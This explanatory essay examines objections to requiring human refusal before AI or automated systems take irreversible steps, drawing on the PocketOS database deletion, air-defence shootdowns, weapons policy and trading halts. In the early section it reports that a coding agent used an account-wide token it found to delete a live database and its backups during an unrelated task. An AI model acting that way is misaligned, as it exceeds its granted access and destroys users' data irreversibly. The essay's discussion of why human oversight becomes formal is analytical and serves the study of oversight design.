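# Objections to requiring human refusal before AI takes irreversible steps: speed, competition and feasibility

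## What a human refusal requirement is, and the three objections to it

A human refusal requirement is a rule that an AI system may not take a step that nobody can undo until a person or an institution has had a real chance to say no. Such steps include destroying the only copy of a company's records, firing a missile, or publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download. Researchers in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have studied for decades what a human supervisor of an automatic system can do. The same question now arises in AI law and office work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column reprinted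 from the Financial Times.

Critics object that people are too slow, that anyone who waits for a human decision loses to a competitor who doesn't, and that the decision eventually becomes a formality. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the kind of human decision they have in mind.

### Refusal and the last reversible moment

Refusal authority is the recognised power of a named person or body to stop an action. A safety adviser who can only object does not have it. A refusal point is a fixed moment in a process at which the action waits until someone with refusal authority has decided. (The phrase "human refusal authority" also appears in the criteria of LUMINA-30, a small online project that offers them as neither law nor certification.)

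In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, with no point at which a human could refuse. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the account from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, says the agent found an access token on the user's machine with permissions over the whole account. It used the token to delete the database as a step towards fixing something unrelated. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The backups appeared to be lost too, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours. If an employee had made the same deletion in Railway's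 dashboard, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours so that the deletion could be undone, but the agent sent its command through the API, the channel that programs use, which ran it at once.

An action is irreversible here if it cannot be undone within the time that matters without unacceptable expense or harm, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. People have to judge it in advance, on what they know at the time. Railway did eventually recover the PocketOS data, but anyone deciding beforehand whether the deletion needed a human check would have had to treat it as final. Two weeks earlier, another customer had lost a storage volume through the same channel, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The later recovery also could not make up for 30 hours without bookings at a business that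 runs on them.

The last reversible moment is the latest time a refusal can still change the outcome. For the API deletion, it fell just before the command ran. Days later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that API deletions, too, could be undone for 48 hours. Railway added no reviewer or approval step, but it moved the last reversible moment to two days after the command, which made it easy to refuse a deletion when that had been impossible before.

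Publishing a model's weights raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work, and an open-weight model is one whose developer lets anybody download them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that openness helps research and lets others adapt a model to their needs. But nobody can recall the weights once they are out, so a 48-hour window can't be added afterwards. Users can copy, retrain and redistribute them without the developer being able to see or influence what they do, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes decisions made before release.

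A developer can still build in refusal points before it publishes a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the staged release of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it under controlled conditions, then more users got access through an API, and the developer released the full weights only after safety evaluations. At each stage before the last, the developer could have stopped and withdrawn access. The framework also calls for suspending any release that crosses a red line. If evaluators discover the danger only after the weights are published, the developer can no longer suspend the release, and others have to try to limit the damage.

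### Formal oversight and effective refusal

A refusal is effective if it comes before the step becomes irreversible, is based on adequate information, and is obeyed. Formal oversight is human approval that exists on paper, whether or not it could change the outcome.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing a system reduces risk only if four conditions hold together. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would prevent the harm. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to see the danger and choose that action. They need self-control, which includes both attention and freedom to act, so a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition. And they need fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't want to stop the harm won't.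 Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence the system "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or decisions that the overseer's workplace ignores by default. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add time to the list, and say that approval becomes largely formal without usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome.

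A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval to act, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. Either arrangement can provide effective refusal or only formal oversight. A clerk who approves everything unread is in the loop but provides only formal oversight. An operator on the loop can refuse effectively if they can see clearly what the system is doing and have a working way to stop it and a minute to spare.

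*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements by how the human's answer can affect the machine's output. It uses the term "trivial monitoring" when the person can only let the machine finish or halt it, as with a bare power of refusal, and recommends more involved arrangements in which the machine puts questions to the person along the way. The paper grants that halting is a crucial safety role, but finds this setup especially exposed to fatigue, automation bias (accepting a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong) and lack of courage to press stop. This warning applies to refusal requirements in general, because the person who holds the veto may have learned nothing during the process about what they are vetoing.

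### The timing condition

A refusal can be effective only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}} < T_{\text{irreversible}}$$

where the time to detect and the time to irreversibility both run from the point at which the dangerous course begins, the time to decide runs from detection, and the time to stop runs from the decision. The left side is how long people need to notice the problem, make up their minds and bring the action to a halt. The right side is how long they have until the last reversible moment.

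Chemical engineers already design by a rule of this kind. When pressure or temperature in a plant starts to climb, the "process safety time" is the interval before the hazardous event if no person or safety system intervenes. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, first estimate it by dividing the remaining margin by the rate of change. One compressor they studied had an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C, so a rise of 8°C a minute (a rate chosen here for easy arithmetic) would leave an operator five minutes to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. Industry guidance recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this when a plant relies on the alarm for safety. Akintoye and Harrow simulated the compressor and two faults in a distillation column, and in all three cases the time available was well below the guideline.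 They concluded that the alarms did not count as protection, even though each would have sounded with a trained operator there to hear it. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an industry body for plant operators, adds that the automatic safety system should be fast enough under worst-case conditions.

When a self-driving car first struck and killed a pedestrian, in March 2018, the arrangement for human control satisfied a requirement on paper but failed this test. Uber had placed an employee at the wheel who could brake or steer at any time. Chiodo and colleagues set out the sequence from the accident investigation. The system first registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left, and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left. Human reaction time is about 0.2 seconds, so the left side of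 the inequality equaled the right before the brakes could take effect. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The driver was partly to blame, having looked down for the last six seconds, and an alert driver might have seen the pedestrian without any warning. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for the driver to do, and relying on unbroken attention in those conditions builds in a large T<sub>detect</sub>.

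Detection can be slow even when every other step is fast. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, studied computer break-ins using a similar model, which the security writer Winn Schwartau introduced in 1999. In the 150 incidents with exact figures, victims took 198 days on average to discover the attack. In the five incidents where the time needed to get data out could be determined, thieves took between two days and two months.

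If an action waits for a person's approval, the system cannot reach the last reversible moment by itself, and a reviewer can take a week. The timing condition is then met almost automatically, provided the system holds or stops when no human decision arrives in time. If it proceeds by default, the reviewer again has a deadline. Holding the action does not pause outside events, though. Missiles keep flying and competitors keep working, so meeting the timing condition means accepting whatever happens during the wait.

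### Why irreversible steps get a rule of their own

The case for accepting that drawback is that someone who wrongly refuses a step can usually approve it later, but someone who wrongly approves an irreversible step can't undo it.

Let *p* be the probability that a step is harmful, *H* the permanent loss if it is harmful and goes ahead, and *D* the loss from delaying it if it is harmless. The expected loss is *pH* from approving and (1 − *p*)*D* from refusing, so refusal is the better choice whenever *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, the permanent loss is 1,000 and the loss from delay is 5. Approving then has an expected loss of 10 and refusing one of 4.95, so refusal is the better choice even though the step would be harmless 99 times in 100. Delay also lets evaluators keep testing an unreleased model, and what they learn can still change the decision. Economists call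 the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

This works only if *D* is the loss from a delay. A refusal that nobody revisits is a permanent loss too, so a sensible requirement needs a way to approve a step that was previously refused.

An important exception arises when waiting itself closes options. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and lists delayed diagnosis among the risks, alongside missed findings and unnecessary treatment. If a hospital holds the tool's warning until a senior radiologist is free, the patient may die because of the delay. *D* then includes an irreversible loss, perhaps as large as *H*, so the presumption in favour of refusal no longer applies, and the choice depends on comparing two bad outcomes and their probabilities. The exception is easy to apply too broadly,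 because almost every delay closes some option for somebody. It deserves weight when a person can name the option, say when it closes, and show that the loss is comparable to the one the refusal would prevent.

### The speed objection

A proponent would argue as follows.

1. AI systems act, and their effects become permanent, faster than a person can detect, decide and stop.
2. Slowing such a system to human pace throws away the benefit that justified using it.
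3. Where the threat does not wait, as in air defence or emergency medicine, delay does irreversible harm of its own.
4. So a refusal requirement either fails the timing condition or meets it by causing the kind of loss it exists to prevent.

The first premise has plenty of support. The Financial Times column describes how military "kill chains", the sequences from finding a target to striking it, are shrinking from hours to minutes or even seconds. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) accepts that highly autonomous systems typically outrun human reactions and make real-time monitoring impossible. But it disputes the second premise, arguing that designers can reduce the speed or scope of a system's decisions until its supervisors can keep up.

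How much a refusal requirement slows an agent down depends on how much of its work has to wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that traces which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, holds the irreversible one for a person, and carries on with everything that does not depend on it. If that works, it delays only a few steps instead of the whole job. Railway's undo window avoids even that delay.

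A case supports the speed objection only if measured times show that people could not have refused before the last reversible moment. There must also have been no earlier refusal point that would have served the same purpose, such as the decision to switch the system on or to limit what it may do. Evidence that past holds caused real losses would strengthen the case. An undo window, a narrower scope or a stop decided in advance that prevented the harm with tolerable drawbacks would be evidence against the objection.

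### The competition objection

Here the complaint is that a refusal can be timely, well informed and obeyed, and still achieve nothing.

1. Waiting costs a company customers, investors and staff, and costs a state military or economic position.
2. Rivals who are under no such requirement will not wait.
3. A rival who goes ahead either takes the same irreversible step or gains a lead that the one who waited cannot recover.
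4. So a unilateral pause, a halt by one party without a matching commitment from its rivals, punishes the careful and leaves the world no safer. It may leave it less safe, if the rivals are careless.

A legislature can change the second premise for companies, because it can bind every developer in its territory at once. States have no legislature above them, so they need agreements and a way to check that the other side is keeping them. This is why the objection is usually strongest when applied to states.

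Open-weight releases show how the third premise might hold. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on hands-on biological knowledge that could assist misuse. Leading open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports. If OpenAI had refused to release its model, someone seeking such help could have downloaded a rival's. The risk that a release adds to what already exists is usually called "marginal risk", and by that measure a single refusal can look pointless. When every release is judged this way, each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one,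 as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow its race, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories, a common standards body and an international agreement that includes China. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. President Trump called such warnings a "hoax" and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose." Links' *The silent bomb*, an opinion article hostile to the companies, takes the episode as an admission that none of them can stop alone. That reading is plausible, but executives also have reasons to prefer a rule that binds their competitors, and saying that a company cannot wait does not show that any company has waited and lost ground.

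Better evidence for the objection would be a case in which a developer or state held back, lost ground it did not regain, and saw a rival take the same step soon afterwards. Evidence against it would be pauses that lost little ground, or rivals who slowed down in response. A delay that gave others enough time to prepare before the rival caught up would also count against it, because the refusal would have changed the outcome even though the step happened anyway.

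### The feasibility objection

Some critics would welcome human refusal if they thought it was on offer. They doubt that it is.

1. A refusal prevents harm only if the reviewer has the time, information, independence and power to make it count.
2. Organisations that profit from running AI have reasons to ration all four, and human attention fades even where they do not.
3. Approval therefore becomes routine, while the paperwork goes on showing human control.
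4. That is worse than having no requirement, because others relax their own safeguards and the reviewer takes the blame.

Many of the arguments for the second premise come from Gaube and colleagues, who want oversight to succeed. They say that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, that explanations of an AI's output do not guarantee that anyone understands it, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. They add that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems made of many interacting agents. The Financial Times column mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Sterz and colleagues also cite earlier critics who find it awkward that companies often build these systems to outdo human experts and then appoint the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

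Critics support the fourth premise by pointing to who is held responsible when a system fails. After the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the employee at the wheel, despite allegations that the technology was flawed and the company's safety culture poor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. But to show that a human check is worse than nothing, and not just often worse than it looks, critics also need evidence that people dropped other protections because they trusted it.

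The premises describe conditions that an organisation can change. It can give reviewers fewer and more important decisions, protect them from reprisal, and make sure the stop button works. Airlines have spent decades training pilots in how automation fails and having them occasionally fly by hand. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated errors, but judge the research as a whole to be mixed.

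A low refusal rate proves little, because reviewers who never refuse may be inattentive or may be overseeing a system that works. A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers stop under ordinary workloads and deadlines. Poor results would support the objection, as would records of refusals that managers overrode or that failed to stop the machine. The objection would be much weaker if reviewers caught most of the planted errors and their refusals held even when they were expensive.

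## Air defence: refusing an automatic shot within seconds

The speed objection is at its strongest in missile defence, where people who deliberate too long are often the ones the missile kills.

### How much time a crew has

An air-defence crew first detects an object on radar. The crew and its computers then classify it by its speed, height and course, and by identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the right reply. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Next, a person or the software decides whether to engage, and the launcher fires. Crews can destroy some interceptors in flight, so for those the last chance to stop the shot comes a few seconds after launch.

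The curve of the earth limits how early a ship can see a low-flying missile. The distance in kilometres at which the missile comes over the horizon is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{radar}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right)$$

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. At three times that speed it arrives in about 30. The crew loses part of this time while the radar establishes a track and while the interceptor flies out, and would like some left over for a second shot if the first one misses.

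An officer may have time to decide whether to fire at a single missile that is 90 seconds from impact. If twenty missiles are due to hit at that moment and each decision takes ten seconds, the officer can deal with only nine before the rest hit. Davidovic (2022) points out in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, can track and engage more than 100 targets simultaneously. No crew could approve that many shots separately, so crews have an automatic mode in which the software classifies targets and fires unless an operator intervenes.

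Leaving a weapon's automatic mode off can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a last-ditch gun that could find and shoot at missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. On that setting it would not fire unless someone acted, and although nobody had decided against firing, no one acted in time.

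### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Sixteen years later, in the invasion of Iraq, American crews had the opposite problem when their Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, and its main job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, with eight successes and one probable success.

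The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that their training had not taught them to recognise false alarms. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed, had they held fire. So the crew had time to refuse this shot, though if the missile had been real, the delay would have put their own lives at risk.

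The second was a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and a commander who saw the track ordered the launchers made ready. The system then fired at once, without an order to fire. The last chance to refuse the shot was when the commander ordered the launchers made ready, but the people involved don't seem to have realised this.

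Measured against the number of friendly flights, the system hardly ever went wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one for roughly every 20,000. But the share of a system's targets that are friendly depends on how many enemies there are to shoot at:

$$\text{friendly share} = \frac{eN}{eN + M}$$

Here *N* is the number of friendly flights, *e* is the fraction of those flights the system engages by mistake, and *M* is the number of enemy missiles it engages. With two mistakes and nine missiles, the share is 2/11, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up about 0.2% of the targets. A crew could be right that its computer almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile, even if nearly one in five of the targets it engages is friendly.

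The Board also said that operators had learned to trust the Patriot's software, and it described the system's operating protocol as largely automatic. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

SpaceNews took this to mean that the Patriots had too much autonomy, which is a fair reading of one of the Board's three criticisms. The other two were that the military's encrypted IFF worked very badly and that air-defence systems did not share their data. The Board also warned that the evidence was often too limited to establish exact causes. Giving operators more control would not have repaired a transponder that was not transmitting. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot crew was already in the loop, had a minute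 to think, and approved what the computer showed them.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, but the captain himself decided to fire. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. They sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply, and some reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

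The aircraft was climbing, and the Navy's investigators found that Aegis had recorded the climb correctly and had picked up a civilian transponder code. They attributed the mistake to stress and to what they called scenario fulfilment, in which people fit new information to the attack they already expect. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. He also knew about the attack on the Stark in the same waters a year earlier.

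The Tornado's crew died because people accepted a computer's wrong classification, while the passengers of Flight 655 died because people misread correct information from a computer. Citing only one of these cases can make either the software or the operators look like the obvious safeguard. The Vincennes case also shows that time alone isn't enough, since nobody refused the shot even though the captain had more than three minutes and checking the altitude again would have taken seconds.

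Earlier decisions also contributed to both disasters. The captain of the Vincennes had taken his ship into a surface fight beneath a civilian air route, where any aircraft from Bandar Abbas was likely to look threatening. In 2003 Patriot crews had no assigned role against aircraft, only permission to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, yet they operated in a way suited to a massed missile attack. Commanders could have reconsidered this way of operating in the ten days between the two Patriot shootdowns.

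### Directive 3000.09

American policy relies mostly on such earlier decisions. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. A person does not have to approve each shot. American policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

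The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

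Defences against sudden mass attack don't need that senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or crewed vessels and vehicles, from "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The armed services must still test these weapons under realistic conditions, train the operators, carry out a legal review, and provide clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. It can therefore fire without further operator input within those limits, but once it reaches them, its default is to stop or wait if no operator responds.

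The restriction to equipment would not have protected the aircrews in 2003, because the computers had classified their aircraft as missiles. The definition of "operator-supervised" is similarly weak. It requires a design that lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but a stop control can meet that requirement even if a tired crew with half a minute would rarely use it in time. The protection therefore depends on how realistic the testing is.

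A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have come out. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's requirement.

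Congress may set some of the policy in law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported in November that negotiators were still working on the final text. Liang links the Senate's interest to unease about the Pentagon's recent policy, including its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards against fully autonomous weapons.

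The Senate draft would create a repository of system failures and near misses, which addresses a failure from 2003. The IFF fault had appeared in many training exercises before the war, and the Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The case for automatic fire is spreading beyond defence. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. The doctrine gives the speed of future warfare as a reason why completely autonomous systems may be necessary, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, so a lack of time is a much weaker excuse for not asking a person than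 it is for a ship with a missile 30 seconds away.

### Moving the refusal earlier

If nobody has time to refuse a shot, a commander can still refuse to let the weapon take shots of that kind. Hours before an attack, the commander can limit where the weapon may fire, at which class of target, for how long, and in which operating mode. The Aegis naval combat system already allows this. It has four levels of autonomy, and a commander combines preset "doctrines" that assign different levels to different threats. A ship might fire automatically at anything very fast and very low, but need an officer's approval to fire at an object at the height and speed of an airliner.

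Michael Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that most human control should apply to the system as a whole. Every air defence must balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of attacking the wrong target, and he thinks commanders should set that balance beforehand because an operator under fire will not set it consistently. Operators would then watch for signs that the system was going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of its engagements, instead of second-guessing each shot. Taking the Patriots out of automatic mode after the Tornado was lost would have been a refusal at the system level.

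But an early decision depends on a forecast, which may be wrong. The Patriot's designers had prepared it to face large numbers of enemy missiles, but commanders used it when many friendly aircraft were flying. A commander can reduce this risk by making the automatic mode expire after a few hours unless someone renews it, though this only helps if that person checks what has changed.

Choosing a zone is also a poor substitute for choosing a target when the weapon is used for attack. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), human operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software reportedly selected the specific target, believed to be propane tanks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier attack near Bakhmut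 in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". A person who picks an area where everything will be killed can't spare someone who walks into it later or tries to surrender.

The sky around a warship is much emptier than a town, and most objects flying at the ship at twice the speed of sound are weapons. The early decision is therefore far more reliable there, though Flight 655 shows that it is an imperfect substitute even there. The International Committee of the Red Cross's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which could leave missile defence largely alone. The directive also distinguishes between people and equipment, but only to decide which weapons can skip senior review.

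Early decisions can become a formality too. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on six of them had identified risks in operational use, and that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, critics who doubt that a crew can refuse a shot within seconds have no reason to assume that an understaffed office will refuse just because it has months to decide.

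### Whether a person in the loop helps at all

Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military ethics, thinks human approval can be the wrong safeguard even when there is enough time for it.

Her first argument is that some systems, such as those that defend a ship at superhuman speed, may get better results without a person approving each step. Where tests show this, requiring that approval for the sake of safety makes things less safe.

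Her second point is that developers can remove human control while leaving the person in place. They test a weapon together with its operators. Suppose the operators keep rejecting correct identifications whenever something that looks like a school bus is nearby. The developers remove that distracting detail from the display, and the operators start to agree with the computer. Accuracy rises, but only because the developers adjusted the display to get that agreement.

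Her third argument is that, given equally good information, there is no significant moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets for a weapon to find, though many people see one. On this view, an officer who decides to shoot a uniformed man carrying a rocket launcher towards the base does much the same thing as one who sets an automatic defence to engage anybody who fits that description.

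The first argument is persuasive within its limits, and Davidovic accepts that it also supports keeping a person in the loop when that makes a system safer. But it is hard to know which tests to trust. The Patriot stopped the missiles it was meant to stop, and its automatic mode would have looked excellent in a trial with many missiles and few friendly aircraft. Tests need to reproduce the mix of targets that crews will face, including the many occasions when the right decision is to hold fire.

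Better tests also partly answer the second argument. Developers who only count how often operators accept correct identifications will produce operators who accept everything, so they also need to plant errors. If a new display leads operators to agree more often but also to miss more of the planted errors, it has damaged the safeguard. Davidovic's warning still applies to any programme that doesn't test with planted errors, and supporters of human control have begun to say something similar. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, Military Times reported.

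The third argument holds only if the information is equally good, and this is its weak point. An officer choosing a single target uses what is known at that moment. A description written before launch gets older while the weapon searches, and the man with the rocket launcher may have dropped it. The difference is small for a defence that fires within seconds of detecting something, but it could be large for a weapon that circles over an area for hours.

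Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, defends human judgment from experience, though his example is of a human mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, when he was a US Army Ranger platoon leader, radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He now thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that a person must still make the decision in close ground combat because software cannot infer intent from a confused scene. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where most missile defence takes place.

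Santoro would reply that if the cues people use are systematic, engineers can build them into the software, and that if a situation is too new for the software, a stressed operator is unlikely to do better. This argument is persuasive when the operator knows only what the computer knows, and Santoro limits his claim to that case. An operator with a separate source of information, such as a radio link to the unit that controls friendly aircraft, can catch an error the computer cannot detect. In 2003 a Patriot battery could be almost cut off, with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. A person approving shots in such a battery could add little except delay, but the British inquiry thought that delay alone would probably have been enough for the computer to reclassify the Tornado.

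## Stock market trading halts: stops decided in advance

Computers place and match most orders on a modern stock exchange within a fraction of a second, so nobody could approve each trade. Exchanges therefore use trading halts, also known as circuit breakers. Exchanges and regulators decide in advance how far prices may move. When prices reach that limit, a computer halts trading, and people get a few minutes to work out what is happening.

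### How a halt begins and ends

In the United States, market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies. If it falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and that neither can begin in the last 35 minutes of trading.

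The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, describes how a halt works. Before the market opens, the system that collects share prices from all the exchanges calculates the day's three trigger values. From 9:30 it receives the index once a second. When the index crosses a trigger, the system alerts the whole market, and each share's home exchange sends a message halting trading in it. Traders can cancel orders during the halt, and most exchanges let them enter new ones. After 15 minutes the home exchange holds an auction, which matches the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. Other exchanges can resume trading the share only after its home exchange reopens it.

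A separate rule, called limit up-limit down, applies to individual shares. It sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes.

The exchanges propose these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, approves them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022) shows how thresholds go out of date. The first ones, adopted in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. Those falls equalled 12% and 19% of the index at the time, but share prices rose so much that by July 1996 they equalled only 4.5% and 7%. The SEC approved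 higher thresholds in 1997, but the first halt, that October, came after a drop of 4.5%, which the industry thought too small to justify one. In 1998 the exchanges switched to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in 2010, and the present levels date from 2012.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares. Much of it concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about European government debt.

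- 2:32 pm: A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- 2:41 to 2:44: High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of these contracts and now began selling them. Heavier trading made the fund's program sell faster. The E-mini fell about 3%.
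- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. Buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.
- 2:45:28: An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumed, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.
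- 2:45 to 3:00: Many individual shares went on falling. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a cent or less and some at $100,000. By about 3:00 most prices had returned to normal.

The market-wide halt did not take effect. The Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger, and under the rules of the time even a 10% fall after 2:30 pm would not have stopped trading.

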